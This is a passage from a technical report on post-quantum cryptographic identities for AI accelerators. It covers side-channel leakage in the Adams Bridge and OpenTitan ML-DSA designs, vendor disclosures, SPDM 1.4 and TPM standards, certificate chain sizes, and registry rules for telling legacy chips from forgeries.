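A chip can also pass the test and still leak, because the test compares averages and can miss leaks that appear only when someone combines measurements from several points in the calculation. A failed test shows that power use depends on the data, but not that anyone can recover the key.

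Iskander and Kirah looked at the seven layers that Adams Bridge doesn't mask. Adams Bridge's designers acknowledge that "leakage naturally emerges" there but consider it impractical to exploit. They reason that an attacker has to guess two 23-bit numbers at once, which gives 2⁴⁶ possibilities, and that shuffling multiplies the work again in each layer. Iskander and Kirah estimate that this reasoning implies a total of about 2⁸⁸.

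They dispute both parts of the argument. The shuffling chooses among only 64 orders in each layer, whereas a full shuffle of 64 steps would allow about 2²⁹⁶. An attacker can also attack each layer separately, so the difficulty doesn't multiply across layers. They estimate the work at about 2⁶¹ on assumptions that favour the designers, and at between 2¹⁵ and 2²⁷ on assumptions that favour the attacker. A laptop could handle the lower figures, while the highest would be very expensive. The range is too wide to say with confidence how safe the unmasked layers are.

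Their paper also calls for some caution, because its third version withdraws or corrects dozens of earlier statements. For example, the first two versions reported that a simulated part of the circuit containing the masked layer had passed the leakage test, but it failed with corrected inputs (t = 13.2). The measurement also included an unmasked layer, so the leak may not come from the masking.

| Design | What the researchers measured | Measurements | Result |
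|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, no masking or shuffling | Power use of a programmable test chip | 10,000 | Secret coefficients recovered |
| May 2025, partly masked | Simulated bit changes | 11,000 | Strong leakage, no key recovered |
| Design in the February 2026 paper, partly masked | Power use during critical operations | Up to 1,000,000 | No first-order leakage found |
| Public design files, 2026 audit | Simulation of the inverse conversion | 20,000 | Leakage found, no key recovered |

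The designers of Adams Bridge have answered the 2025 attack by masking the multiplication it exploited, and the later tests cover that multiplication. They haven't fully answered Saarinen, because they defend the unmasked layers only by arguing that they are hard to attack. *Structural Dependency Analysis for Masked NTT Hardware* (2026) similarly reports that the designers regard some of the places researchers have flagged as intentional trade-offs. In the designers' favour, Iskander and Kirah searched the literature up to September 2026 and found no published attack that recovered a full key from the protected design.

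For accelerators, the designers may have assumed too weak an attacker. Their analysis leaves out *profiled* attacks, in which someone first studies an identical device to learn what its leaks look like. An owner of 1,000 GPUs has plenty of identical devices, and anyone can download the circuit design. Research on attacks against masked ML-DSA is also at an early stage. When Hermelink, Ning and Petri (2025) began their analysis, they described the threat to protected versions as mostly unclear.

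A buyer could ask for an independent laboratory test of the finished chip. The type of certificate matters because, according to Saarinen's 2025 slides, testing of ML-DSA under the US FIPS 140-3 scheme mostly checked for correct results, while the higher levels of the international Common Criteria scheme include attempts to attack the product.

### OpenTitan's programmable design

OpenTitan's developers chose to run ML-DSA as a program on a small arithmetic processor beside the main one. lowRISC, the not-for-profit company that manages OpenTitan, describes the design in *A side channel hardened hardware accelerated implementation of ML-DSA in OpenTitan* and says the program keeps sensitive values masked throughout. Saarinen, the critic of Adams Bridge, advised lowRISC on this and so is not a neutral judge between the two designs.

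Masking in software alone was too slow. In lowRISC's tests, it increased the time for an ML-DSA-65 signature about 24-fold, from 4.5 million clock cycles to 107 million. Conversions between the two kinds of share and a related addition step caused 89% of the extra time. The developers therefore added a hardware unit for just those operations, which increases the arithmetic processor's area by about 9%. Memory accounts for much more of the extra area, because masked values need twice the space.

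lowRISC's engineers put the remaining overhead at two to four times the running time of an unprotected version, according to Electronic Design's *Building an Efficient Side-Channel-Resilient Post-Quantum Root-of-Trust Design* (May 2026). lowRISC has elsewhere given a figure of less than 30%. The two may use different baselines, and the higher one comes from preliminary measurements, so it is the safer one for planning.

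| | Adams Bridge | OpenTitan's new design |
|---|---|---|
| How it runs ML-DSA | Fixed circuit | Program with a fixed masking unit |
| Masking | Multiplication and one of eight layers | All sensitive operations |
| Average signature | 146,800 clock cycles | About 3.1 million clock cycles |
| Evidence so far | Up to one million measurements on selected operations | Formal proof for the masking unit, full measurements still to come |
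| Masking can change after manufacture | No | Yes, except in the masking unit |

OpenTitan takes about 21 times as many cycles to sign. At 200 MHz, that is about 15 milliseconds, which is fast enough for attestation. Its more complete masking is an advantage, but lowRISC hasn't yet measured the whole program on a test chip or protected it against attackers who deliberately disturb the calculation. Existing OpenTitan chips can't run the program because it needs nearly 32 KB of data memory and their arithmetic processor has only 4 KB.

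### If a leak appears after manufacture

Suppose researchers find a practical way to extract ML-DSA keys from both designs in 2031. OpenTitan's maker can send out a firmware update with better masking, provided that the new program fits in memory and the flaw isn't in the masking unit. An update can't repair that unit, but the formal proof covers it. lowRISC expects to need firmware updates because protecting older algorithms took many years and ML-DSA is more complicated.

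A maker that used Adams Bridge would have fewer options. It could limit how often the chip signs, which would slow an attacker but might also delay honest verifiers. It could run masked ML-DSA on Caliptra's ordinary processor, but this would be slow, and the chip would have to enrol a new key because firmware can't read the existing seed. A better circuit would help only chips not yet built. *Drop-In Masked Modular Reduction for ML-DSA* (Karabulut and Azarderakhsh, 2026) already proposes a smaller and faster masked version of one of ML-DSA's arithmetic steps.

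Firmware can sometimes work around a flaw in a fixed circuit. Saarinen noticed that Adams Bridge outputs 64 zero bytes when it rejects certain malformed signatures. Firmware compares this output with part of the signature, so a forged signature with zeros in the same place could have passed. The developers added a check for this in March 2025, before any maker could have sold a chip with the finished design. A power leak is harder to correct in firmware because it happens inside the circuit during the calculation.

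As with the secrets extracted from AMD's Milan processors, an update can't make a copied key secret again, so the maker would have to revoke the certificate and certify a new key. An owner who wants to extract the key also has reason to refuse the update. Verifiers can demand a report from the new firmware, but the owner could delay the update until the key has been extracted. The maker would therefore need to set a deadline for updating and assume that the key in any chip that missed it may have been copied.

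## Which accelerators and protocols can use post-quantum identities

Neither Nvidia nor AMD appears to have documented a post-quantum identity for any accelerator it sells or has announced. But some marketing for their products mentions post-quantum cryptography and encrypted links, either of which a buyer could easily mistake for a post-quantum identity.

### Three claims that sound alike

A post-quantum firmware check stops a chip from running firmware with a forged signature. A post-quantum identity lets a verifier recognise the chip even after forgers can break elliptic-curve cryptography. Post-quantum link encryption protects data in transit from someone who records it now, hoping to decrypt it later.

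A chip can have any one of these without the other two. Suppose a GPU checks its firmware with LMS, encrypts its links with ML-KEM, and identifies itself with P-384. Its data sheet could truthfully list both the firmware check and the link encryption as post-quantum, but the smuggler in the Singapore example could still forge the GPU's replies with a quantum computer.

Many product announcements are about encryption. One on Business Wire advertises Qrypt's gateway software for BlueField, Nvidia's line of network processors, as complying with CNSA 2.0 and protecting recorded traffic. Neither feature changes how a BlueField chip proves its identity. Nvidia's cuPQC software is even further removed from chip identity. It uses a GPU to run ML-KEM and ML-DSA for other systems, at more than a million operations a second according to the Linux Foundation's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Alliance Brings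 Accelerated Computing to Post Quantum Cryptography*. The GPU signs with keys the user loads, and its own identity key stays the same.

### Product by product

Nertney and Mandakolathur leave authentication algorithms outside the scope of their paper on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. The newer Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, encrypts every bus, according to VentureBeat. Nvidia doesn't seem to have disclosed whether that encryption or the chips' identities are post-quantum. Converge Digest reports that the BlueField-4 network processor uses SPDM 1.1 for attestation. SPDM added ML-DSA in version 1.4, so BlueField-4 would need a newer version to present an ML-DSA identity over SPDM.

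Nvidia also helped found Caliptra, but its GPUs don't necessarily contain it. ABI Research's *Caliptra 2.1 RTL Released by CHIPS Alliance* describes Nvidia as having a proprietary root of trust for each family of GPUs and network processors.

AMD has gone further with its Venice server processors, due in partners' servers from the last quarter of 2026. StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* lists an improved root of trust with "RSA-4K and post-quantum algorithms", and ITdaily's *AMD Epyc Venice* also reports post-quantum cryptography there. Neither article names the post-quantum algorithms or explains what they protect. They may be used for firmware signatures, since the root of trust also lists RSA and AMD's microcode check uses it, but this is a guess. AMD advertises secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs for its MI400 accelerators but doesn't name an algorithm for either.

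| Product | Post-quantum firmware check | Post-quantum identity | Post-quantum link encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Links encrypted, algorithm not disclosed |
| AMD MI400 accelerators | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | GPU links encrypted, algorithm not disclosed |
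| AMD Venice host processors | Possible, purpose of the algorithms not disclosed | Possible, purpose of the algorithms not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Google TPUs, Microsoft Maia, AWS Trainium | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Intel processors and accelerators | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Chinese accelerators | Not established | Not established | Not established |

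"Not established" is a weaker finding than "not disclosed", because these makers may have published the answer. The evidence about them is mostly indirect. elsiejang1 writes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's TPUs don't yet support confidential computing, though a TPU could still have an identity key without it. Amazon has its own hardware root of trust, Nitro. Microsoft developed Adams Bridge. In *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post, Bryankel (2025) reports "broad adoption" of Caliptra but names no chip that contains it. ABI Research noted at about the same time that no vendor had announced a product line using Caliptra. Intel belongs to the CHIPS Alliance too, but the system that replaced EPID still uses elliptic curves.

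Chinese makers may use China's own algorithms, which SPDM has supported since version 1.2. The signature scheme, SM2, is also based on elliptic curves, so Shor's algorithm would break it too.

Nvidia's confidential computing requires a host CPU that can isolate a customer's virtual machine, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. The customer checks the CPU first, then runs the GPU check inside that virtual machine. If a forger can fake the CPU's report, the operator can read the customer's data before it reaches the GPU, even if the GPU has an ML-DSA identity. An export registry that only needs to identify the GPU doesn't depend on the CPU in this way.

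### What SPDM 1.4 adds

DMTF, the standards body behind SPDM, published version 1.4 in May 2025. This version supports ML-DSA at every security level, all versions of SLH-DSA, and ML-KEM, according to DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025). The bodies responsible for PCI Express, NVMe storage and TPMs joined DMTF in promoting the update, according to StorageNewsletter's *Industry Standards Groups Advance Security with SPDM Standard*. A May 2025 link between SPDM and storage devices also lets a server check its disk drives with the new algorithms.

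A chip with both P-384 and ML-DSA-87 identities has a separate *bank* of up to eight certificate slots for each algorithm. Before version 1.4, an administrator could manage only the bank for the algorithm the current connection used. Version 1.4 added commands that work on any bank, so an owner can connect using P-384 and install ML-DSA certificates. The owner has to do this before P-384 is broken, as with any enrolment that relies on the old key.

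SPDM 1.4 doesn't support hybrid signing. Each connection uses only one signature algorithm, and SNIA's *SPDM Post-Quantum, Authorization, and Storage* (2025) repeats this limit and invites suggestions for version 1.5. A verifier that needs both a classical and a post-quantum signature would have to connect twice, once with each algorithm.

To prevent downgrade attacks, the chip also signs the messages in which the two sides chose an algorithm. That defence fails once an attacker can forge P-384 signatures.

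### Certificates with one algorithm or two

Software recognises the algorithm in an X.509 certificate by a standard numerical identifier. The internet standard RFC 9881 provides identifiers for ML-DSA, and an amendment described in IEEE 802.1's *P802.1AReg Support for ML-DSA* would add them to the IEEE's device identity standard. *Proposed Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Amendment to 802.1AR-2018* (Fedorkow, Micciche and colleagues, 2025) describes the amendment as mostly a matter of adding the identifiers. The IEEE group expects many governments to start requiring post-quantum identities in the devices they buy.

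Certificates that involve two algorithms are harder to standardise because there are several ways to combine them. DMTF's *SPDM WG Plan of Support for Post Quantum Crypto (PQC) in SPDM* (2024) lists three proposals that were then drafts:

- A *composite* certificate treats an ML-DSA key and an older key as a single key, and its signature contains one of each kind. Software that doesn't know the combination can't use the certificate at all.
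- A *paired* certificate contains the information needed to rebuild a second certificate that uses another algorithm. Older software can ignore the extra information.
- *Related* certificates remain separate files, but one contains a hash of the other.

Related certificates would suit a chip with two parallel certificate chains, as in Caliptra 2.1. If the ML-DSA certificate contained a hash of the P-384 certificate, a verifier would have better evidence that the maker issued both to the same chip than a matching serial number provides. Composite certificates might be the easiest way to add hybrid signing to SPDM, since the protocol could negotiate each combination as a single algorithm.

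### Post-quantum TPMs

A TPM usually proves its identity by decrypting a secret that a certificate authority has encrypted to the TPM's endorsement key. If the TPM returns the secret, the authority certifies a separate attestation key, which the TPM then uses to sign reports. A post-quantum TPM therefore needs ML-KEM for its endorsement key and ML-DSA for its attestation key.

Version 1.85 of the TPM 2.0 specification supports both ML-DSA and ML-KEM, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026). It also adds signing commands, because the TPM has to take in the whole message for ML-DSA, whereas older algorithms sign a short hash. The group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile (PTP) Specification* sets out what PC TPMs must support. Version 1.07 allows larger messages between the TPM and the rest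 of the machine, and specifies which ML-KEM endorsement certificates a TPM must have.

The Trusted Computing Group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* (August 2026) defined two terms for buyers. A "PQC-ready" TPM already meets version 1.07, while a "PQC-upgradable" one can meet it after an update in the field, as long as the update process is safe from quantum attack. That condition rules out TPMs that check updates only with RSA or elliptic curves. The organisation's certification programme wasn't ready for these TPMs that month, so buyers had to rely on the makers' claims.

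The Trusted Computing Group points out that a PQC-ready TPM doesn't make the whole server ready. In a server with eight GPUs, the TPM can show which server is answering, but each GPU still needs its own post-quantum identity.

### The maker's signing equipment

To issue ML-DSA certificates, a maker needs hardware security modules that support the algorithm. Thales' *Strengthening the Fundamental Security Pillars for Caliptra*, a July 2026 sales brochure, advertises modules that can sign certificates and firmware with ML-DSA. A brochure is weak evidence of how well the modules work, but it suggests that makers can already buy them. Signing speed shouldn't be a problem, since a factory that makes a million chips a year needs only about two device certificates a minute.

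The maker also has to replace the certificate authority keys above the chip's own key, because a forger who broke an authority's P-384 key could certify any ML-DSA key. Every certificate in the chain therefore needs a post-quantum signature, and every verifier needs a copy of the new root.

NVIDIA's online services need new keys too. One supplies reference values, one reports revoked certificates, and one checks attestation reports for customers. If these services kept using elliptic-curve signatures, anyone able to forge them could approve a fake GPU, list malicious firmware as genuine, or report that a revoked certificate was still good. NVIDIA can change the services after selling the chips, so they are less urgent than the boot ROM, but verifiers' software has to change at the same time.

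### The size of an ML-DSA certificate chain

Consider a chain with a root, an intermediate and a device certificate, all using the same algorithm. Each contains one public key, one signature, and other fields such as names and dates. If those other fields take 400 bytes per certificate, the size of the chain is

3 × (public key + signature + 400).

For ML-DSA-87, this is 3 × (2,592 + 4,627 + 400) = 22,857 bytes. For P-384, it is 3 × (96 + 96 + 400) = 1,776 bytes, ignoring a few bytes of formatting. The ML-DSA chain is about 13 times as large.

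This makes little difference over PCI Express or a data-centre network. Nvidia gave a talk at the CC Summit (2026) on attesting a whole Vera Rubin rack as one system. If all 108 of the rack's GPUs and CPUs had chains of this size, a verifier would download only about 2.5 MB.

The *baseboard management controller*, a small computer that monitors and manages a server, may have a much slower connection. It often communicates with components over a two-wire bus that carries 100,000 bits a second. Each byte takes nine bits, including one for acknowledgement, so the bus carries at most about 11,100 bytes a second.

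| | ML-DSA-87 | P-384 |
|---|---|---|
| Three-certificate chain | 22,857 bytes | 1,776 bytes |
| Complete chains that fit in 64 KB of storage | 2 | 36 |
| Requests needed with a 2,048-byte buffer | 12 | 1 |
| Time to send the chain on the slow bus | 2.1 seconds | 0.16 seconds |
| Time to send one new signature on the slow bus | 0.42 seconds | 0.01 seconds |

These times exclude packet headers and pauses, so real transfers would take longer. If eight GPUs shared the bus, sending all their ML-DSA chains would take at least 16 seconds, compared with just over one second for P-384. That delay is tolerable when a server starts, but could be a nuisance if the controller downloaded every chain once a minute.

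According to DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), a verifier can ask for a hash of each certificate chain and skip the download if it already has a copy. The device still has to send a new signature over the bus for every check, and at 4,627 bytes the signature is too big for the 2,048-byte and 4,096-byte buffers in DMTF's examples. With buffers of those sizes, the device has to send its reply in pieces, which SPDM has allowed only since version 1.2.

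Storage is also manageable if the maker plans for it. Every GPU of a model has the same root and intermediate certificates, so the driver can supply those, as it does for the H100. The GPU then needs to store only its own certificate, about 7.6 KB. A chain signed with the strongest compact version of SLH-DSA would be much harder to handle, because its three signatures alone take 89 KB. That is more than a 16-bit length field can represent, although SPDM 1.4 also has 32-bit fields.

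### How many chips in 2032 will have old identities

Makers seldom publish how many accelerators they ship, so any estimate depends on assumptions about growth. The estimate below is of the number of chips still running at the end of 2032. It assumes that each chip works for exactly seven or ten years and that annual shipments grow at a constant rate.

The other assumption is when makers switch to post-quantum identities. In the early case, half of the accelerators made in 2028 have one, and all of those made from 2029 do. The late case moves these dates to 2030 and 2031. The early case is plausible because new purchases for US national security systems must comply with CNSA 2.0 from January 2027, and Caliptra 2.x gives makers a design they can copy. The late case allows for a slower switch, since neither Nvidia nor AMD has announced an accelerator with a post-quantum identity.

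| Yearly growth in shipments | Early switch, 7-year life | Early switch, 10-year life | Late switch, 7-year life | Late switch, 10-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 55% | 64% | 75% |
| 30% | 18% | 26% | 43% | 49% |
| 50% | 11% | 15% | 33% | 36% |

With 30% growth and a ten-year life, between a quarter and a half of the accelerators running at the end of 2032 would have only an old identity. Delaying the switch by two years adds 23 percentage points to that share. Faster growth reduces the share but not the number of old chips. A registry of ten million accelerators would include 2.6 million old ones if the switch came early and 4.9 million if it came late.

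Old chips account for a smaller share of computing power than of the number of chips. If each year's accelerators are also 40% faster than the previous year's, the old ones provide 7% of total computing power in the early case and 23% in the late one. A regulator looking for large training runs might therefore worry less about old chips than one counting chips alone. They would still matter for export enforcement, because they include the chips already sold abroad.

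Some owners will have to retire old chips sooner. Slides from the CoCo Summit (2026), a meeting on confidential computing, give 31 December 2030 as the CNSA 2.0 deadline for phasing out equipment that can't support its algorithms. National security systems should therefore have no such accelerators left by 2032, but the deadline doesn't bind commercial clouds.

### Accepting old chips without accepting forgeries

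Once forgers can break P-384, they will want to pose as old chips, because verifiers can't ask those for an ML-DSA signature. A verifier can add several rules, each of which closes off one kind of forgery:

| Rule | What it prevents | What a forger can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any valid P-384 chain | Nothing, once P-384 is broken | Invent chips or impersonate real ones |
| Require ML-DSA from every chip known to have it | Impersonating a newer chip with P-384 alone | Invent chips of older models |
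| Accept P-384 only from keys on a closed list | Inventing old chips | Compute the private key of a listed chip |
| Also require a signature from a post-quantum host | Impersonating a listed chip without a genuine host | Use a genuine host that the forger owns |

For the second rule, the verifier should look up the chip's serial number in its own records instead of relying on the chip's report of what it supports. Some older chips will gain an ML-DSA key through an update, so the record should also change permanently the first time a chip enrols one. After that, the verifier would refuse a P-384 signature without an ML-DSA signature, even if the owner blamed a faulty update. A chip that had really lost its new key would have to enrol again by another method.

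The closed list contains a hash of the public key of every chip made without a post-quantum identity. The maker's factory records are the best source, because they include chips still in warehouses that have never contacted a registry. The maker has to complete the list and sign it with a post-quantum algorithm while P-384 is still secure. After that, nobody may add a chip, even if a buyer produces a convincing certificate for one that seems to be missing.

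With the closed list in force, a forger has to impersonate real chips. The registry might detect a chip that answers from two places, but not if the forger owns the real GPU and keeps it offline. A signature from the host server doesn't solve this either, because the smuggler can leave a genuine server in Singapore to sign replies from a computer that has the missing GPU's key.

A bank can avoid this remaining risk by refusing old GPUs, but an export registry should keep them listed, mark their signatures as weak evidence and inspect a random sample in person. If 1% of the old chips in a registry were missing, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the missing chips. At ten minutes a chip, inspecting the sample would take about 50 hours, plus travel.
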